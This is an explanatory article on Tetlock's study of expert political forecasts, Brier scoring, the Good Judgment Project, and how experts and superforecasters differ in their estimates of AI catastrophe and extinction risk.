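# Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment study and the debate over whose AI forecasts to trust

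## How Tetlock tested expert forecasts and what the scores showed

*Expert Political Judgment* is a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From 1984 to 2003, he asked 284 political and economic experts to put probabilities on future events, then scored their forecasts against what happened. On average, the experts did only a little better than random guessing. They did about as well outside their own fields as within them, and fairly simple statistical rules were more accurate. Writers have overstated these results ever since by citing the book as proof that experts can't predict anything.

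The later debate keeps returning to two groups of forecasters, domain experts, who work professionally on the subject of the question, and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The name "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped lead from 2011. The two groups now give very different odds on how dangerous AI will be. How much the 2005 study can help a reader choose between them depends on what Tetlock measured and what he compared it with.

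### Why Tetlock kept score

Tetlock got the idea for the study while serving on a committee during the Cold War. At 30, he was by far its most junior member, and he listened to famous specialists make authoritative predictions about the Soviet Union that contradicted one another. None of them changed their minds when they heard counterarguments, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019).

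Events didn't settle such arguments either. If a specialist says that something "might happen", the probability could be 0.1 or 0.9, so no outcome can refute the claim. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that when a forecast is clear enough to fail, the two standard excuses are that the event almost happened or that it still will. In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock finds similar defenses in the argument over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up, some supporters of the war asked for patience, some thought the weapons had gone to Syria, and some argued that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make. Tetlock's remedy was to make people commit to numbers in advance, and to collect enough forecasts that good and bad luck would roughly cancel.

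The 284 participants' work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends" (quoted in Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who typically had a doctorate and averaged more than 12 years in their specialty. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, so the study did not publicly identify who forecast well or badly.

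### The questions

A typical question offered three possible answers. Collins gives two examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In one, experts judged whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. In the other, they judged whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a probability of 70%.

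The questions were about events in the news at the time. The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* quotes examples from the critic Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review of the book: whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev, whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf, and whether Canada would break up, which many of the experts expected. Each participant answered questions inside and outside their own field, mostly about events one, three or five years away.

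Published counts of the forecasts in the study differ. Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361 forecasts, Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give some 28,000 predictions, and the 2014 paper by Tetlock and colleagues gives about 29,000. These are almost certainly two ways of counting the same data. A question with three possible answers produces three probability estimates, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The division isn't exact, so a few questions must have had a different number of answers or lost one. The smaller figure, which is nearly a hundred questions per expert, better reflects the amount of evidence, because the third estimate on any question follows from the other two.

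### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 70% can't be right or wrong, but many forecasts together can be scored for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Discrimination, which some papers call "resolution", is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who gives every event the same probability can be perfectly calibrated if that probability matches how often the events happen overall, but their forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

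The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$ and $o_i$ is the outcome. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and total certainty in the wrong direction scores 1. The score then splits into three parts:

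$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination}$$

Calibration error and discrimination both use forecasts grouped by the probability given. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which the forecaster can't affect.

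If three of ten yes/no events happen, the base rate is 30%, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 80% for five, of which three happen; 0% for the rest, none of which happens | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
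| C | 90% for five, of which two happen; 10% for the rest, of which one happens | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Chance | One third for all ten | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.211 |

A knows only the base rate. B is a little overconfident, since 60% of the events B put at 80% came true, but B distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and easily got the best score. The last row is the chance baseline, which Tetlock nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp. It is the score from giving every possible answer the same probability, and that probability is one third when there are three possible answers, as there were on Tetlock's typical question.

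C scores much worse than the chimp but does know something, because the events C called likely happened twice as often as those C called unlikely, 40% of the time against 20%. If C had said 40% and 20% instead of 90% and 10%, the calibration error would have been zero and the score would have dropped to 0.20, slightly better than chance. C's problem is overconfidence, which a Brier score alone doesn't distinguish from ignorance.

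The same thing happens on a full three-answer question. The chimp's equal split scores about 0.222 whatever the outcome. An expert who puts 80% on one answer and 10% on each of the others scores 0.02 if the favoured answer is right and about 0.487 if it's wrong. To beat the equal split, that expert has to favour the right answer about 57% of the time. An expert who did so half the time would still score worse than the equal split, even though random picks would be right only a third of the time.

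### How the experts did

Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert's forecasts were "only slightly more accurate than random guessing". The margin varied with how far ahead the experts were forecasting. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance on questions about events five years away.

Tetlock also gave questions to psychology students at Berkeley, as stand-ins for people without professional knowledge. They did far worse than the experts, and worse than random guessing. This is the study's only major comparison with laypeople, and retellings seldom mention the result.

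Tetlock used the word "dilettantes" for professionals forecasting outside their own field, such as a Latin America scholar forecasting Soviet politics. Dilettantes did about as well as specialists, according to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Years of experience made no measurable difference either. Some knowledge did help, since the students fell well short of the professionals. But Gardner and Tetlock conclude that in this kind of forecasting, more knowledge stops improving accuracy surprisingly early, at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

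Tetlock also compared the experts with mechanical rules. The simplest kind predicts that whatever has been happening will continue. The average expert did slightly worse than that, though LeCompte notes that people beat or tied some of the cruder rules. Formal statistical models, which forecast a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, beat every group of humans by a wide margin.

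Experts lost to extrapolation partly because they expected too much to change. People in the study overestimated the probability of change, and LeCompte reports that specialists did this more than dilettantes. Specialists also overrated rare events more. In one of Tetlock's side experiments, imagining how an event could come about made it seem more likely, which may explain these errors. The effect was stronger for experts, who presumably have more material to draw on. Someone who knows Quebec's politics well can describe several plausible ways Canada could break up, but extrapolation correctly predicted that it wouldn't.

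The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock called this the book's major finding in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. He said that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of their sure things didn't. If "sure" means 100%, those sure things score 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 the experts would have scored by saying 50%.

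But the same two figures also show discrimination. Events the experts called certain happened about 73% of the time, while events they considered nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. A chimp that assigned every outcome a one-third probability would show no such gap. The experts seem much like forecaster C, but with more knowledge.

### Were they worse than a chimp?

The best-known version of the result is from Menand's review, which says that people who spend their lives studying the world are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes that passage. The sentence just before it, which Isegoria reproduces, is narrower and compares experts with an equal three-way split only "on the first scale". The first of the two scales was calibration, so Menand's line presents a result about calibration as a result about forecasting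 in general. If the three answers come up about equally often, someone who always gives each a one-third chance is almost perfectly calibrated without even knowing the question, but scores zero on discrimination.

Tschoegl and Armstrong are more careful, writing that forecasters "frequently" did worse than if they had assigned equal odds to the three possible outcomes (better, same and worse). That can be true of many people and many questions even if the average score is slightly above chance. Gardner and Tetlock describe one group of experts that did clearly worse than chance and another that did modestly better. The groups differed in their style of thinking, and Tetlock calls them hedgehogs and foxes.

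In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, published in October, Harford (2026) gives the milder version, that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". This is a fair description of the average and is close to what Tetlock wrote in 2011.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a 2024 paper on forecasts that ran for up to 25 years, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues dispute the claim that the original study showed experts forecasting no better than dart-tossing chimps. They write that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They stand by the findings that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

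The difference between "barely better" and "no better" has had political uses. Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union and said the country had had enough of experts, cited the book as a reason to doubt economists' warnings. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that this was "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He thought ignoring experts completely was dangerous, though he didn't claim they would turn out right about Brexit. The scores support checking an expert's forecast against the base rate and putting less confidence in it than the expert does, but not replacing it with a layperson's hunch, since the nearest thing to laypeople in the study came last.

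### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it was unfair to experts. His first complaint, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, is about which questions Tetlock asked. The book's appendix says questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan argues that the typical expert in the field must be the judge of what is dumb, and that a question looks dumb to experts when they all agree on the answer. He concludes that the rule removed the questions on which expert knowledge is most solid and left controversial ones. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but he denies that the study shows anything about their core findings.

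He later objected to the answer options too, in an essay for *Critical Review* that he summarises in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*. Tetlock had divided the possible outcomes into sensible ranges before anyone answered, which helped the chimp. If the question were whether a national economy will halve, double or do something in between next year, the chimp would give each answer a one-third probability and score 0.222, while any economist would put everything on the middle answer and score 0. Setting ranges like 1.75% to 3.25% is the part of the work that takes knowledge, and the chimp benefits because somebody else has already done it.

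Caplan is right that the gap between experts and chimps depends on how hard the questions are, and this is the best reason to distrust any comparison of the two. The researcher chooses the questions, and including enough easy ones would make the experts look brilliant.

The objection weakens the other comparisons much less. Dilettantes and extrapolation rules faced the same questions and the same ranges as the specialists. Easy questions, such as whether the economy will double, would have raised all their scores together, because a political scientist would also get them right, and so would a rule that predicts more of the same. Collins similarly argues that extrapolation is the baseline that matters and that the experts did poorly against it. However, Tetlock's rule would have tended to exclude questions on which specialists agree among themselves and educated outsiders believe something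 else. Much of Caplan's own research is about such differences between economists and the public, and a test built from those questions might show a real benefit from expertise.

*Critical Review* held a symposium on the book in 2010, and Tetlock replied to his critics there. In the 2024 paper, Tetlock and colleagues write that a fair test needs questions of middling difficulty. Asking who will be president in 25 years is too hard and favours people who think forecasting is hopeless. Asking whether North Korea is a greater proliferation risk than Ireland is too easy, since nobody needs special skill to answer. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out easy questions if the aim is to find out what specialists add to common knowledge, but it means that comparing experts with the chimp doesn't measure how much they know in total. Caplan also charged that the book did too little to stop populists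 from misusing it. Tetlock's remarks about Gove and about reviewers who exaggerated suggest that the two men don't disagree much on this.

Tetlock and colleagues themselves also cautioned in 2014 that the study wasn't designed to bring out anyone's best work. The experts answered alone and anonymously, with no prize for accuracy and no public embarrassment for error, and Collins suspects that many answers came off the top of the head. The scores therefore show how experts ordinarily judge, which is useful for assessing a television pundit, but not how well people could forecast with training, colleagues to argue with and a reason to care about the score. In 2011 the research arm of the US intelligence community began funding research on that question.

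## Foxes, hedgehogs and the Good Judgment Project

Experts varied widely in accuracy, and Tetlock spent much of the book looking for what separated the better forecasters from the worse ones. Education, years of experience, an academic job and access to classified information made no statistically significant difference, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias. Better-known experts tended to be slightly less accurate. Experts on the left and right did about equally well, as did realists and idealists, though moderates were somewhat more accurate than extremists.

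Style of thinking had the strongest correlation with accuracy. Tetlock called the two ends of the scale foxes and hedgehogs. Foxes combine many partial explanations and distrust grand theories, while hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere. The names come from a 1953 essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus about a fox that knows many things and a hedgehog that knows one important thing. Everyone on Tetlock's scale was a professional, and a lifelong specialist could be a fox. Levine, in *on hedgehogs and foxes*, makes the common mistake of describing Tetlock's foxes as generalists and his hedgehogs as specialists with deep expertise.

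### Measuring the difference

Tetlock placed experts on the scale with a 13-item questionnaire, which another Overcoming Bias post, *Quiz*, reproduces with simplified weights. In the most heavily weighted item, people read an explanation of Berlin's distinction and say which animal they are. Agreeing that politics is inherently unpredictable, more like a cloud than a clock, counts towards fox. Disliking questions that have many possible answers and getting annoyed with people who can't make up their minds both count towards hedgehog. Most of the items are about how comfortable someone is with uncertainty and disagreement, and only a few mention politics.

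Collins reports that foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the results on one scale, where higher is better and the average expert scores zero. Foxes scored 0.015, the dart-throwing chimp −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs was four times the gap between the average expert and the chimp. But foxes scored below the rules that extrapolated from each case's recent past (0.025 and 0.035) and far below the best statistical models (0.07).

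Specialist knowledge helped foxes, who forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but seems to have hurt hedgehogs, who forecast worse inside theirs. This helps explain why specialists and dilettantes forecast about equally well overall. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did worst.

The most likely explanation is overconfidence. A specialist with one big idea can find facts to support it in almost any situation, so knowing more makes the specialist more confident without improving the idea. Tetlock and colleagues found that experts with a high need for closure, the trait they associate with hedgehogs, were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on longer-range questions in their own field. Overconfidence does more harm to long-range forecasts because distant events are harder to predict and the experts' confidence doesn't fall to match.

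### Changing their minds

Tetlock also tested how experts reacted when events surprised them. Under Bayes' rule, how far a belief should move depends on how likely the event was if the belief is true and how likely it was if the belief is false.

For example, suppose an expert is 80% sure that hardliners control a government. The expert thinks a major reform has a 20% chance this year if the hardliners are in control and an 80% chance if they aren't. Then the reform passes. The probability that the hardliners are in control should now be:

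$$P(\text{control} \mid \text{reform}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

The expert should drop by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs about 19%. If the chances of reform under each view stay the same, the difference carries over into next year's forecast:

| | Hardliners in control | Another reform next year | Brier score if it happens |
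|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | 80% | 32% | 0.46 |
| Full Bayesian update | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Typical fox | 62% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Typical hedgehog | 74% | 35% | 0.42 |

After seeing a prediction fail, the hedgehog puts the chance of another reform only three points higher. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs moved their estimates in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, which made the outcomes less surprising to them. Foxes did this less.

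Foxes had their own weakness, which was giving detailed scenarios too much probability. Tetlock asked some experts to forecast whether Canada would break up. They gave probabilities to many detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total was 1.58 on average and 2.09 for foxes, who found too many of the scenarios plausible. After the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

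### A defence of hedgehogs

In *Judging Judgment*, an essay for the *Critical Review* symposium, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that Tetlock hadn't given hedgehogs a fair chance. Tetlock had recruited people mainly for their knowledge of facts about a country or problem, not for their command of theory and methods. But someone who studies why governments tighten or loosen control over human rights might predict Chinese policy better than a China specialist. Few scholars of international politics took this approach, so the study provided little evidence of how well it works.

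Bueno de Mesquita's main evidence was his own game-theory model, which calculates the outcome of an issue from estimates of each player's position, influence and level of interest. In one test, it sorted countries into autocracies, democracies and cases in between for each year from 1981 to 2008. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for always guessing the middle category.

Gardner and Tetlock answered a similar argument from Bueno de Mesquita a year later, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). They thought he might be right, but wanted a neutral referee and a tougher benchmark. Beating 80% of the experts who supply a model's inputs isn't enough, because the simple average of those experts' forecasts often does that too. In Bueno de Mesquita's own figures for 162 European Union decisions, his model had a mean error of 22.8%, compared with 22.5% for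 a weighted average of the players' starting positions. His model did have the lower error on the nine decisions with complete data, 8.9% compared with 11.8%, and he considered most of the other decisions a poor fit for it.

His objection limits what the fox result means. Tetlock's hedgehogs mostly applied their big ideas by intuition, and their failure doesn't show that a formally worked-out theory would fail. The statistical models that beat everyone in the study also applied one method to case after case. Gardner and Tetlock concede that hedgehogs may make more than their share of correct predictions about dramatic events, while also raising many false alarms.

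Hedgehogs also did much better as a group than individually. Collins reports that their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs have different big ideas, so their errors partly cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. A fox who weighs several conflicting views is already doing some of this averaging alone. An organisation can therefore get better forecasts by improving how it combines the forecasts of the people it has, without having to find unusually wise people.

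### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five research teams from 2011 to 2015. Each team could recruit forecasters and combine their answers however it liked. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Members of the project describe it in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* as an attempt to improve on the forecasting record in Tetlock's earlier study through training, collaboration and the wisdom of crowds.

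The tournament asked hundreds of questions about subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, and the score covered every day it was open, so being right early improved their scores.

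The project recruited thousands of volunteers online. They weren't a cross-section of the public, since 83% were men and 57% had postgraduate training. Almost everything else about the test had changed since the first study as well:

| | Expert study, 1984–2003 | Good Judgment Project, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 284 political and economic professionals | Thousands of volunteers, many highly educated |
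| Horizon | Mostly one, three or five years | Mostly one month to a year |
| Incentives | Anonymity and no prize | Open competition and promotion to elite teams |
| Feedback | Often years away | Scores as questions closed, with time to improve |
| Working method | Alone | Alone, in teams or in prediction markets |

The volunteers' good results therefore don't show that they would have beaten Tetlock's original experts. The shorter horizons alone would have made their task easier. The useful comparisons are between groups that answered the same questions in the same tournament.

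### What made the forecasts better

The project won easily. Its best method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of a control group of untrained forecasters working alone by 60%. Kokotajlo infers that a figure like this means a 60% lower Brier score, such as 0.08 instead of 0.20. The project randomly assigned many of its forecasters to different conditions, so it could measure the effects of several parts of its approach separately.

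Training took about an hour and covered base rates, common biases and how to average several estimates. It improved accuracy by about 10%, and the benefit appeared in all four years. Trained forecasters recorded which lessons they had used, and only one, comparing the case with similar past cases, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Some of the benefit may have come from extra effort, since trained forecasters also updated their forecasts on each question more often.

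Working together helped by a similar amount. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that forecasters did about 10% better in teams or prediction markets than alone, though Kokotajlo quotes a figure of 23% for teams. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

Each year the project also took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. In the second year, five teams of 12 superforecasters beat the accuracy targets IARPA had set for the fourth year. Superforecaster teams beat the prediction markets by 15% to 30%. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were at 100 days.

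Tetlock and colleagues write that superforecasters showed no regression towards the mean, the usual slide back to average after a lucky year. But only about 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo. Both can be true, because elite teams and a flattering title may have raised the group's scores while some members dropped out of the top 2%. By luck alone, only about 2% would have kept their place, so the project had clearly found real skill. It is less clear how much of the later success came from the forecasters themselves and how much from the special treatment, and Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments to find out.

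The biggest single gain, about 35% over a plain average, came from the statistics. The project's algorithms gave more weight to forecasters with better records, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. One standard way to do this is:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 2$, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The average is adjusted because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is therefore cautious. If many people reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence supports a higher number. The adjustment can also worsen the Brier score. In this example, it improves the score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

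As a rough check, cuts of 10%, 10% and 35% compound to about 47%, less than the 60% advantage over the control group. Closing the gap would take a further cut of about 24%, which is in the range of what the superforecaster teams added. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) add another factor, letting people express finer differences in probability than a few verbal categories allow.

The fox questionnaire mattered less in this system than the scores. Open-minded thinking helped predict accuracy in the tournament, but a later paper, quoted by the forecaster Misha Yagudin, concluded that asking people about their thinking patterns doesn't help identify who will be consistently accurate. How they updated their forecasts was more informative.

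### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

The best-known evidence for the skill of the project's top forecasters is a 30% margin over US intelligence analysts. An early published source is David Ignatius's November 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Karvetski's *Superforecasters* (2021), a paper published by the company that grew out of the project, still gave the margin as "over 30%".

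People usually cite an unpublished study by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues to support the figure. It found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts over 139 questions. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment executives, point out in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column came out. They don't know what Ignatius had seen.

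More importantly, the winning method in Goldstein's comparison combined forecasts from regular forecasters and superforecasters, weighted them and sharpened the result. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, which Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe as one of two crowd-forecasting systems that the intelligence agencies sponsored and then struggled to use in their reports. The 34.7% therefore reflects both a difference between people and a difference between ways of combining their forecasts.

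In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin tried to separate the two. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts' market, but the volunteers' plain average was notably worse. This suggests that much of the margin came from the algorithm, and that the same algorithm might have improved the analysts' forecasts a lot. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agree that no direct comparison exists. Their closest evidence is that a superforecaster market in the following year did about as well as the winning algorithm, which is encouraging for superforecasters but relies on a different set of questions.

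It's also doubtful that the analysts count as domain experts here. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, notes that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The analysts had also volunteered for the market, and volunteers may be better forecasters than their colleagues, according to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019). These two problems would bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

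Leech and Yagudin searched for every study that compared forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. That study was an unpublished extension of earlier work. The reviewers were still 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they found the claim that forecasters beat experts poorly supported.

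Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies hadn't included any superforecasters. That is a fair objection to using the review as evidence that superforecasters are no better than experts, but it also means those studies can't show that they are better. Hatch added that combining the two groups gives the best results. Ruhl sees forecasting platforms mainly as a way to identify good experts more reliably than by looking at who has a PhD.

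## How far experts and superforecasters disagree about AI risk

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group changed its views much during the four months of discussion.

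### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and each team summarised its members' main points. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast about 2100 until 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Participants gave their own probability and predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts. The closer their predictions were to those answers, the better they scored. The idea is that if capable people are all trying to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answers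 is to try to find it yourself. In one experiment, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to scoring against real events. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

The method works less well when people know that a group disagrees with them. Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but expects superforecasters to answer 0.5%. The expert scores best by predicting 0.5% for the superforecasters, however good the expert's own reasons for 10% are.

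### The estimates

The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
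| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, but the two estimates are one in 5,000 and one in a million, and people are bad at telling such small probabilities apart. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to an example in the report, where the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied with a guess that the effect was smaller for tournament participants.

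The groups also disagreed about dangers other than AI. Experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. People sometimes quote these figures as estimates for AI alone. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is.

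Superforecasters still took AI risk seriously. They considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100, though about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce different existential risks, both they and the experts gave the largest share to AI.

Part of the gap came from doubts about how soon very capable AI will arrive. A closing survey asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

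In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, lower than the median superforecaster did. Hadshar suggests that this would justify giving low estimates more weight if reciprocal scores track long-range accuracy. However, that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

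### Why debate changed so little

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published paper on the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when any result that could embarrass them is decades away. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

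The first of these observations is weak evidence, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The overestimate is harder to explain away, though a person who misjudges what other forecasters think can still be right about AI.

The format may have been partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. That participant's team had about a dozen members, most of them with anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

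### Who took part

The XPT's experts weren't a representative sample of people who work on AI. The organisers advertised for participants in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members work on AI risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

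People who already worry about AI may be more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. If so, the experts' median partly reflects who chose the field. But what they learned there may also have made them worried, and the XPT can't separate the two explanations. It is also unclear how much technical knowledge the experts had. The organisers said the group included well-published AI researchers and generalists at think tanks, but one participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

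Skilled forecasters also disagree with one another about AI risk, so anyone who wants to defer to them has to choose which ones. The XPT superforecasters' first estimates of AI extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Thirteen of its members contributed to that estimate. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity and a takeover might not kill that many, but the different wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The forecasting site Metaculus fell between them, at about 4% for catastrophe.

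### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 "sceptical" participants, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and 11 "concerned" ones, whom they expected to put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

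Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and several had strong forecasting records. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants. The organisers picked the two groups because they disagreed, so the study is useful for finding out why the gap persists, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

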